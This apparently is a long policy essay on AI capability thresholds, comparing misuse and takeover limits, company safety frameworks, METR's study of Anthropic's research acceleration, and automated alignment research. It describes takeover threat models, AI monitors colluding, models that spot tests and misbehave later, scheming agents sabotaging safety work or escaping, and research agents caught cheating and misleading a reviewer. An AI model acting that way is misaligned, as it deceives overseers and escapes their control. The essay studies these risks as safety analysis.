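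This objection is logically sound, but it underestimates the politics. People who think an AI system will never try to take over have little reason to pay for defences against one that could. On the other hand, although everyone agrees that terrorists exist, Anthropic found that its thresholds did little to create the consensus it had hoped for about how dangerous its models were.

### Existing law

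Biological weapons and hacking are already crimes, so when a company warns officials about them, those officials have laws and staff to deal with them. Shah and colleagues note that societies are fairly good at preventing deliberate mass harm, through police, intelligence services and the threat of prison. AI could weaken those protections by giving attackers expertise, helping them avoid detection and reducing their need for accomplices. The threat of prison is unlikely to deter an AI system that acts for itself, and nobody has comparable experience of policing one.

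The newer AI laws can't explain much of the focus on misuse, because companies' frameworks seem mostly to have influenced the laws, rather than the reverse. Anthropic says the principles behind the early frameworks helped to inform policy, and that governments in California, New York and Europe have since begun to require such documents. When OpenAI (2026) had to show how it complied, it published a separate document and kept its existing framework as the foundation. A legal explanation for the focus on misuse therefore has to rest on older laws about weapons and crime.

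But of all the explanations in the table, the one based on those laws fits the record worst. If the laws had determined which threats got thresholds, nuclear weapons would surely be among the last to lose one. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological threats only as a research category, and Anthropic removed both from its policy in February 2026 without giving a reason. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, suggest that the company may no longer think these threats likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic removed references to cyberattacks at the same time, though hacking is still illegal.

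### Thresholds a company can afford to cross

Critics' simpler explanation is that a company that wants to keep developing AI will prefer misuse thresholds. After crossing one, it can usually add filters and continue, but if it built a system capable of takeover, its only option might be to stop.

Anthropic's history supports part of this. The company introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 and went on training and selling models. But people understood its old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at the next thresholds, which covered more serious help with weapons and a dramatic acceleration of AI research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. He writes that declaring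 a threshold crossed "could be extremely damaging to the company", and that he felt enormous pressure to find that the models had not crossed it. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. In February 2026, the company dropped the implied promise to pause.

OpenAI's framework required the company to halt development at the highest thresholds until it had specified adequate safeguards. When evidence emerged in August 2026 that Astra might have reached the highest threshold for cyberattacks, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and set stricter security rules for work on the model. It also announced that it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching those thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Whether OpenAI met its own requirement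 depends on whether the new security rules count as adequate safeguards.

In an earlier post with the same title as his other critique, thezvi complains that Anthropic's requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient", and that people had relied on them to make important decisions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he is also unconvinced by OpenAI's argument that persuasion doesn't meet its criteria. A commenter on Karnofsky's post more bluntly pointed to the fortunes Anthropic's leaders stand to make if the company goes public.

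Anthropic replies that it could have defined its higher safety levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose, so it openly changed the rules before reaching those levels. Karnofsky adds that a company pausing alone in the grey zone would seem to be raising a false alarm and would encourage its rivals. He also thinks staff will report risks more honestly when an honest answer doesn't shut the company down. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but came to accept much of this reasoning. They see three options for a company in Anthropic's position: pause, keep the promise but use its small print to avoid pausing, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last, as long as Anthropic follows through on the new reports and goals that replaced the promise. thezvi agrees that admitting the change was better than hiding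 it, but thinks a company should still face consequences for breaking its word.

The reply is a decent defence of Anthropic's candour, but it nearly concedes the critics' main point. If a company under competitive pressure can't accept a threshold that would stop it, it will tend not to have one. But the critics haven't shown that this pressure favours misuse thresholds in particular. One of the two thresholds that caused Anthropic so much trouble was a misuse threshold. The pressure works against any threshold whose precautions are too burdensome for a company to take, and it affects takeover thresholds most because nobody knows what would make a system past T safe.

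### The case for writing takeover thresholds anyway

Developers who argue that their models are too weak to do severe harm already rely on a takeover threshold, even if they haven't written it down. At some point that argument will stop being true. Someone will have to decide when it has, and it would be better to write the criteria before a valuable new model depends on the decision.

Relying on thresholds for other risks to trigger safeguards against misalignment leaves gaps. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that only the cyber category triggered those safeguards. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at manipulating the company's staff might not have triggered them.

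A written threshold also gives people time to prepare. Shah and colleagues expect AI's general abilities to improve fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and research effort. They want developers to forecast when a model will reach a misuse threshold and have precautions ready by then. The same could work for abilities that a takeover would require, such as evading monitoring. Progress that is smooth relative to computing power and effort can still happen very quickly if AI does the research, which makes starting early more important. A public target can also get many departments to cooperate on work that none of them would have put first, as Anthropic found with its filters.

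Karnofsky's experience is the best argument against all this. A company that commits years ahead may commit to the wrong thing, and its staff then spend their time satisfying the wording of the commitment. The grey zone would probably be even wider for takeover than for biology, where researchers could at least run a trial. W also depends on access and defences, which will have changed by the time a model arrives.

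These are good reasons not to attach an automatic shutdown to an uncertain line, but weaker reasons not to draw the line at all. A company could promise, for example, that once it can no longer show that its models are unable to keep a hidden copy running for a month, it will give outside reviewers full access and stop connecting the models to new systems until the reviewers report. This promise would be easy enough to keep that staff would be under less pressure to deny that the model had crossed the line. It is also the kind of ambitious but achievable goal that Karnofsky recommends.

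### Arguing from ability and inclination together

The main alternative to a takeover threshold is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. It can take account of what a system is inclined to do as well as what it could do. Suppose people will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance that a given model tries to take over and succeeds. The chance that it tries must then be no more than 10% if its W is 1%, and no more than 0.2% if its W is 50%. A threshold set just above W = 1% would allow a weak model that was very likely to try and block a strong one that was very unlikely to. A safety case could, in principle, reject the first and approve the second.

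Shah and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that a developer could use:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause severe harm even if it tried.
- **Supervision:** people would notice harmful actions and correct them in time. The argument fails if AI monitors collude with the system they are watching.
- **Incentives:** the training rewarded the intended goal, so the system should pursue it. The difficulty is showing that this still holds in situations unlike the training.
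- **Understanding:** researchers know enough about how the model works to certify what it will do. They are still far from this.

Only the inability argument rests on capability alone, and stronger models will undermine it. Evidence about motives is much harder to get. To show with 95% confidence that a model misbehaves less than 0.2% of the time, a developer would need about 1,500 independent trials without a failure. Even then, a model that could recognise the trials might pass them all and misbehave later. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, but a low limit on W would still be useful while nobody can produce good enough evidence for a model that might win.

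Karnofsky favours safety cases for stronger models because he doesn't think anyone can yet list the precautions they will need. He would like something like drug approval, where a developer has to address certain topics but has some freedom in how it makes its case. thezvi objects that under Anthropic's policy the company judges its own argument, and that a company can always convince itself if enough depends on it. Drug companies, by contrast, don't approve their own drugs. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 of the policy required outside review of a risk report only if the model was extremely capable and Anthropic had removed a significant part of the report from the public version.

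Safety cases don't remove the need for thresholds either, because somebody has to decide when a developer must make a safety case. METR's template uses tests of ability to determine when a model is capable enough at AI research to need such a case, which the developer must make before its own staff can use the model. The developer can argue from inability, control or alignment. Before the developer trains a leading model further, a third party must approve a separate case that the next step won't cross a dangerous threshold without the necessary precautions.

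## How far apart the two limits lie

Nobody has measured the distance between M, the point at which AI seriously helps people who would misuse it, and T, the point at which it could take over. A company that finds a model past M still has time to prepare for T if the distance is large, but if it is small, a warning about weapons is nearly a warning about takeover. People disagree about the distance partly because some measure it in ability and others in time, and two points can be far apart in ability but close together in time.

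### Units of distance

One way to measure the gap is in points on a capability index. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. If M were at 150 points and T at 180, the gap would be 30 points. But an index averages over skills, while M and T depend on particular ones. A model could gain ten points from better mathematics and coding without getting any better at diagnosing a failed cell culture or hiding from its operators. The score also doesn't measure access or defences, which T depends on too.

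Another unit is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Suppose M is at 40 hours, a working week, and T is at 2,000 hours, a working year. The gap is a factor of 50, or between five and six doublings. This unit suits takeover better than an index does, because a takeover would need a long stretch of work with few mistakes. But the tests are running short of tasks long enough to measure new models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of about 40 hours half the time, when the longest task in METR's test set took 30 hours. At an 80% success rate, his estimate dropped to about six hours, so a gap stated in hours means little without a success rate. Test tasks also usually don't include anyone trying to stop the model.

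Calendar time is the most useful unit for anyone preparing defences, but also the least stable. Converting points into months requires a rate of progress, and that rate has changed. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on three of four capability measures had sped up, compared with a straight line through the data since 2023. The speed-up seems to have come from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Several curves fitted each measure well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. Calendar time also depends on non-technical decisions, such as whether a government blocks a training run.

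### The case for a wide gap

A person who misuses an AI system supplies much of what the system lacks. A terrorist, for example, already has a goal, can do the physical work in a rented laboratory, and can ask somebody else if the system gives a bad answer. An AI system that tried to take over would have to complete every step itself while people tried to stop it.

A toy model shows how much this could matter. Suppose an attacker needs AI for three steps of a biological attack and does the rest without it, while an AI system must complete all 20 steps of a takeover. Suppose also that the system has the same chance of success at every step.

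| Chance of success at each step | All 3 steps of the attack | All 20 steps of the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 51% | 1.2% |
| 95% | 86% | 36% |

If a 12.5% chance of getting through the attacker's three steps counts as serious help, M is a 50% chance of success at each step. If T is where the chance of takeover, W, passes 1%, then T is just under 80% per step. On these assumptions the two limits are far apart, by almost 30 percentage points per step.

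The gap shrinks quickly if the system can fail without being noticed. With three attempts at each step, a 50% chance of success becomes 87.5%. The chance of completing all 20 steps is then about 7%, so a system just skilled enough to reach M would already be past T. The gap is therefore wide only if defenders notice failed attempts and react to them. METR's assessment of rogue deployments gave some evidence that companies could do this in early 2026.

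The argument also assumes that M comes early, which is uncertain. The novices in Hong's laboratory trial got no clear benefit from AI, so a terrorist with no laboratory experience may be less able to do the physical work than the argument assumes. A later M would narrow the gap even if T stayed where it was.

### The case for a narrow gap

Some skills would help both a human attacker and an AI system trying to overcome humanity. A system that can guide a criminal through breaking into a bank's computers can probably do the break-in itself, since hacking requires no physical work. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without an attacker directing them. Skills in biology overlap less with those needed for takeover, but coaching an amateur through a procedure is similar to instructing a hired helper who doesn't know what the work is for.

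Copies of an AI model give it the extra attempts that closed the gap in the toy model. But copies help much less when the defenders learn from the first attempt, because the copies share weaknesses and the last one would face defenders who already knew what to look for.

The third reason to expect a narrow gap is that automated AI research could shorten the time between the two limits. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes economic models in which such automation squeezes many years of progress into months. M and T would still be just as far apart in ability, so people who disagree about whether the limits are close could both be right if some measure the gap in points and others in months.

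### Why the order is not fixed

For a model with no safeguards, T seems unlikely to come before the point at which the model helps novices, because a system able to recruit and direct people despite government resistance could surely teach a biology student. The order is less certain if M includes safeguards or refers to a stronger attacker.

In the earlier example, an AI system added 900 expected deaths a year by helping novices. If its filters stopped 99% of that harm, it would add nine, and the released product might stay below M for several more generations. But the filters would do little to stop a misaligned system working inside the company. Some of the models that matter most are never released to the public. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three such models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026. Outsiders would have to steal these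 models to misuse them, but Anthropic's staff were using unreleased models in their work.

A threshold for state attackers may also be high on the line. The state weapons programme in the earlier example had a 50% chance of success without AI, and AI added two percentage points. If a regulator set the threshold at ten points, a model might need to be better at weapons design than the state's own scientists to reach it. A model that was ordinary at weapons design but exceptional at hacking and deception could reach T before that threshold.

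### Which thresholds developers have declared reached

The dates when models passed each threshold would give a rough idea of how far apart the thresholds are, but developers have not reliably announced them. So far, developers have sometimes announced that a model passed a threshold and sometimes said they were not sure whether it had.

| Date | Developer and model | Threshold | What the developer concluded |
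|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Help with known chemical and biological weapons | Could not rule it out, so switched on ASL-3 safeguards |
| During 2025 | Several developers | Help with dangerous weapons | Could not rule it out, so added safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated research, under the old policy | Not crossed, but hard to rule out |
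| June 2026 | Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Not crossed, but much less clear than before |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Cyberattacks, highest level | Reached |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 | Automated research | Not met, with uncertainty |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic, expected future models | Automated research | Met |

The precautionary entries are weak evidence of what the models could do. If a company adds safeguards whenever it sees at least a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and the chance is close to 10% each time, only about one announcement in ten will concern a model that crossed it. The policy is sensible for safety, but its announcements are a poor way to date M. In Hong's trial, models from mid-2025, the period when Anthropic switched on its safeguards, didn't clearly help novices.

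A finding that a model has not crossed a threshold can be just as weak. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

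The table contains no declaration that a model could take over. Anthropic's statements about misaligned behaviour give a level of risk instead. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that the company called the risk of sabotage from Opus 4 and 4.1 "very low but not negligible". Anthropic called the risk from its models of July 2026 "low". These ratings depend on a model's motives as well as its abilities, so they can't be used to date T.

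If AI reached M in May 2025 and was still short of T when METR tested agents in February and March 2026, the two limits are at least nine months apart. But the May 2025 date comes from a precaution, and if AI didn't reach M until 2026, the record doesn't give a minimum distance. The record is more informative about how fast AI is moving along the line, because its latest entry concerns the pace of research.

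### Anthropic's automated-research threshold

Anthropic wants this threshold to cover any field, such as energy, robotics or weapons, in which very fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, which suits the strengths of current models and is easier to test.

A company can meet the threshold by replacement or by acceleration. Replacement means its models could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. If those staff cost $1 billion a year, a model that did the same work for $4 billion would count.

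Anthropic defines acceleration as AI progress at twice its normal rate, whether the company observes the doubling or expects it. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computers, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Even greater acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues.

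AI progress compounds, so "twice the rate" means fitting two normal years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient at using it, which together give a 9-fold increase in effective computing. Two such years would bring 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means something like an 81-fold increase in one year. An 18-fold increase would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate, since log 18 / log 9 ≈ 1.3.

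The policy also warns against confusing the rate of progress with researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress, because the easier discoveries come first and experiments still need computers. A company's staff could therefore become far more productive without the company reaching the threshold.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study of whether this acceleration is happening. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the equivalent of two and a half people's full-time work and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, data on computing and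 staff numbers, internal surveys, and forecasts for models that didn't exist yet.

They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Their main measurement was the AECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

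thezvi says that someone could argue for a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in the trend only by leaving out the recent unreleased models. By his account, the estimated speed-up has risen from at least 1.5 times in the system card for Opus 5.5, to about 1.7 in a later one, to 1.9 in METR's report. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either, according to thezvi, so its result is a little more convincing than if it had confirmed what the team already thought.

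The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only one way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The first explanation would make the acceleration look larger than it was. If Anthropic had really been gaining 18 points a year when the index showed 15, a current pace of 28.5 would be 1.6 times the old one instead of 1.9.

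METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for most of it, perhaps 80%, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. METR says its estimate may be too high because the AECI focuses on tasks with easily checked answers, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It may also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the AECI has sometimes lagged behind what models achieve in practice.

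Readers can't check much of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to achieve it. That worry is reasonable, but the cuts leave the public relying on the judgement of one small organisation, whose view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

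### Anthropic's determination

Anthropic had been close to declaring the threshold met for several months. Its public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

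On 9 November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and said that the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers and, less confidently, that it had not met the threshold. The next day, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its stock market flotation. In the new text, quoted by Zinner, the company says it has met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Zinner points out that Anthropic doesn't say in the filing which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

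A prospectus is an unusual source for a safety finding. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its existing shareholders hoped to raise up to $64.4 billion from the offering. A company selling shares has a legal reason to mention every risk it can think of, and a commercial reason to tell investors that its research is getting faster. But a false statement to investors is expensive, and eight days earlier the company had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The change of wording probably reflects a real change of view, though it doesn't show whether that view is correct.

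METR's published figures don't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because METR's comparison differs from the one in the policy. With the central estimate of 1.9 and the guess that AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have run at 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 times the old rate. AI would then have raised the pace by about 60% (1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6), well short of doubling it. The same calculation with 2.8, the top of the confidence interval, gives just over two. Thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who nevertheless reads her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it hadn't yet done so in mid-July.

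McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands under its policy. A week later, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the determination on the company's news or policy pages. Under the policy, Anthropic must now take some ambitious precautions. It plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans unconventional security research projects and risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert.

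Meeting this threshold doesn't mean that Anthropic's models are at T, or even near it. METR heard that AI speeds up the company's research mainly by assisting people. It also concluded, according to McCandlish's summary of its report, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. So even in research, where nobody is trying to stop the model, AI helps Anthropic's researchers a great deal before it can replace them. This is the best recent evidence for a gap in ability between helping and acting alone, and the gap should be wider when the model faces an opponent. It is also evidence that such gaps are taking less time to cross.

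### From index points to months

Suppose M and T are 30 points apart on a capability index that normally rises by 15 points a year. The table shows how long it would take to cross the gap at that pace and at several of the rates in METR's study.

| Pace compared with normal | Points a year | Time from M to T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 15 | 24 months |
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 21 | 17 months |
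| 1.5 (low end of METR's interval) | 22.5 | 16 months |
| 1.9 (METR's central estimate) | 28.5 | 12.6 months |
| 2.8 (high end of the interval) | 42 | 8.6 months |

The distance in points is the same in every row. If an 18-month programme to protect water systems began when AI reached M, it would finish six months before AI reached T at the normal pace of progress. If AI progressed 1.9 times as fast, the programme would finish more than five months after AI reached T.

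The pace might also keep rising. If it started at 28.5 points a year and doubled after every 15 points, the first 15 would take 6.3 months, the next 15 would take 3.2, and the 15 after that 1.6. The total would never reach 13 months, however many periods were added. A gap of 300 points would then take about as long to cross as a gap of 30 at a steady pace, so whether M and T are far apart would no longer matter to anyone planning defences. thezvi takes this sort of possibility seriously. He thinks a naive extrapolation could put fully self-improving AI less than a year away, although he says the estimates may be wrong or bottlenecks may appear.

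Some evidence suggests that research doesn't speed up so easily. Staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express, yet progress was only about 1.9 times as fast. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, that power is about 0.26. Doubling productivity again would then make progress only about 20% faster, far less than the runaway case requires.

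But the figure of 12 comes from informal polls, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If the true gain were threefold, the power would be about 0.58, and another doubling of productivity would speed up progress by 50%. If the staff exaggerated, the outlook for further acceleration is therefore more worrying, because a smaller gain in productivity was enough to double the pace.

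Anyone watching for the acceleration will also notice it late, because the models that reveal a new trend come from research done months earlier. At 28.5 points a year, a three-month delay uses up about seven of the 30 points. In its first prospectus, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after the acceleration had occurred. A week later, the company added that this had happened before.

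## What each limit leaves of the useful-and-safe range

People lose little by keeping AI below a capability limit if systems below it can already do the work they want, but they lose a great deal if that work only becomes possible just above it. The useful-and-safe range therefore depends as much on U, the point at which AI becomes useful for a task, as on M or T. The task with the most at stake is making later AI systems safe, because progress on it can move the limits.

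### Carlsmith's sweet spot

Carlsmith calls the strategy of using advanced AI to address the dangers of future AI "AI for AI safety". In March 2025 he described a "sweet spot" for it, in which AI systems can greatly improve safety work but have no real chance of disempowering humanity, given the countermeasures in place. This is the range from U to T when the task is safety work. He counts a lot as safety work, including research on giving AI systems the intended aims, repairing security holes before a rogue system finds them, developing vaccines and cheap diagnostic tests, and helping governments check that nobody is training a forbidden model.

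The definition doesn't depend on M. A model that could coach a terrorist through making a known pathogen may still be in the sweet spot, as long as it couldn't overpower people itself.

The strategy matters because AI also speeds up the building of better AI. Suppose the best models gain 28 points a year on a capability index and are now 30 points below T, while better defences raise T by 10 points a year. The models will reach T in 30 / (28 − 10) years, or 20 months. If AI helped defenders raise T by 20 points a year instead, the models would take 45 months. Carlsmith points out that if only a limited pause is possible, pausing inside the sweet spot would let people use AI's help during that time. He considers this worth bearing in mind but not decisive, because earlier efforts at restraint might make later ones easier. He also admits that a plan to advance quickly and stop at the last moment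 raises doubts about whether the stop would work.

He calls the range past T the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them not to. Safety work could continue there, but only if researchers had learned to shape the systems' motives well enough. The danger varies within this zone. A system that needs thousands of cooperating copies and has one narrow route to power is less worrying than one that could take power alone in a dozen ways.

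Carlsmith regards three objections as the most serious. People may be unable to tell good safety research from bad, AI systems may sabotage safety work while doing other work well, and safety work itself may give them dangerous options, such as a chance to escape.

To address the problem of judging research, Carlsmith would begin with the kinds that people can check. Some safety research has a number to improve, such as how often a model lies, and much of the rest resembles ordinary science, with experiments and predictions. He worries about "conceptual" research, which people can check only by thinking and arguing, as in philosophy. He would use large amounts of automated experimental work to find better ways of checking it. For example, researchers could keep a recent result in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model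 to reproduce it. A method that worked might also help people judge arguments about AI safety they couldn't judge alone.

On sabotage and escape, he thinks the first AI systems able to do this research may not be scheming against people, and that researchers may be able to detect and prevent scheming if they are. As a last resort, people could try to get useful work out of schemers by checking everything, making it hard for them to hold back effort, and closing off their escape routes. He finds this frightening and would want it to be temporary. He is optimistic partly because he thinks the models of spring 2025 were very unlikely to be scheming, but that is weaker evidence about the much more capable agents of late 2026. He also worries that companies won't provide enough time, staff and computing power, and says he has no clever answer to that.

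### Three orders

Suppose M is at 150 points on the index and T is at 180. The table shows how much of the useful range each limit leaves for three tasks of different difficulty.

| Order | Position of U | Useful range below M | Useful range below T |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, M, T | 140 | 10 points | 40 points |
| M, U, T | 165 | None | 15 points |
| M, T, U | 190 | None | None |

In the order U-M-T, AI can do the task before it is dangerous in either sense. At 15 points a year, models reach M eight months after U and T 32 months after U, so people have that long to use them under each limit. A misuse limit would still rule out a model at 175, which would probably do the work much better than one at 145.

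With M-U-T, the result depends on what the rule restricts at M. If it forbids anyone to build a model past 150, no system useful for the task will exist, even though systems between 165 and 180 couldn't take over. If it only restricts who may use such a model, approved users can still use systems anywhere between U and T. Companies' misuse thresholds mostly restrict use. A regulator with the power to block training, as Amodei proposes, could apply the same thresholds to building models.

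With M-T-U, any system good enough for the task could also take over, so a takeover limit rules out using AI for the task. People could do the work themselves, or split off easier parts with a lower U. They could also strengthen their defences, which would open a useful range of 15 points if it raised T from 180 to 205. Otherwise the work has to happen in the spicy zone.

All three orderings can hold at once because U varies with the task. U might be 140 for finding software faults, 165 for improving a training method, and 190 for working out how to build a safe superintelligence.

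### How access moves the limits

M depends on who can use a model and how good the safeguards are. In the earlier example, a model helps novices with a biological attack. If one person in a million would attempt such an attack and a billion people can use the model, there are 1,000 attackers, and the model adds 900 expected deaths a year. If only 2,000 vetted researchers can use it, the expected number of attackers at the same rate is 0.002. Even if the model raised an expert's chance of success by two percentage points, it would add only 0.002 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 0.4 expected deaths a year.

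Theft then becomes the larger danger. With a 1% chance each year that someone steals and publishes the model, the expected toll in the first year is 1% of 900, or nine deaths. Nobody can recall a published copy, so by the tenth year the chance that one is in circulation is nearly 10%, and the expected toll for that year is 86 deaths. A regulator who allowed 500 added deaths a year would place the same model, with the same skills, past M on the open internet and well short of M in the vetted laboratory.

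Vetting users barely changes T, because a model that only three trusted engineers are allowed to use is still dangerous if they have connected it to the company's whole computer network.

Giving a model more connections tends to lower U as well as T. A model that can only exchange text with people might need great insight to improve a training method, while one that can run experiments might find the improvement by trial and error. A connection is a bad choice if it adds a lot of danger for a small gain in usefulness.

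### Evidence on where U lies

The best recent evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to run research agents that tried to fix ten faults in small open models, one at a time. The faults included deception, inventing claims that a source doesn't support, and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief.

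For each fault, other agents first surveyed the literature. Five research agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their findings on a forum. An agent would propose a method, write it up before seeing any results, train the small model for about 30 minutes on one AI chip, and receive a score. The agents weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the test data, and a monitoring model read their code before each run. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

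The score on each test was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that improved from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests would have a geometric mean of 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%, so an agent couldn't do well by mastering two tests and neglecting the third.

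Anthropic reports that the agents improved the small models on all ten faults, closing 26% to 96% of the gap. The best methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all of the longer simulated conversations. These checks matter because the winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had scores with random errors of about five points, the top score would be about 13 points too high.

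Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which the researchers had proposed something. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human ideas closed 20%, but the best automated method was only 20% better than the best human one. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether agents or people are better scientists. It is better evidence about price, since five agents cost $960 for 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each and not counting the chips, while one human researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours.

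The agents didn't seem to need human direction either. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version. This is a striking result for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were only two points apart on Epoch's index, about seven weeks of progress at the usual pace. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether AI could align a far stronger successor. Sonnet 5 had also been working to improve the same kind of score that the researchers used for the comparison.

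For this kind of work, the order may be M-U-T. Opus 4.8 was probably past M by Anthropic's own precautionary standard, since the company had already switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for the weaker Claude Opus 4. If Anthropic had treated that threshold as a ban on building stronger models, the experiment could not have taken place. But M may actually lie later, as Hong's laboratory trial suggested, and U may lie earlier. In a previous study, Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, and it reports that such agents outperformed human researchers.

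The experiment also suggests that agents can be useful with less access. In the sycophancy task, cutting off their internet connection made no detectable difference to the score, while removing their shared forum or the literature survey lowered it. Each condition was run only once, so the evidence is weak, but if the result holds, researchers could close a possible escape route without raising U.

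The agents needed watching, since a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent ran the same model again in the hope of getting a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a cheating attempt. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that later ones might.

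A more basic limitation is that every fault in the study already had tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research is vague and hard to supervise, so even without sabotage, AI could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. A company might then train a more powerful model, wrongly believing it had made that model safe. For such work, U has to mean the point at which the research is reliable, which may come well after it starts to look good.

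### Weak enough to be safe, strong enough to matter

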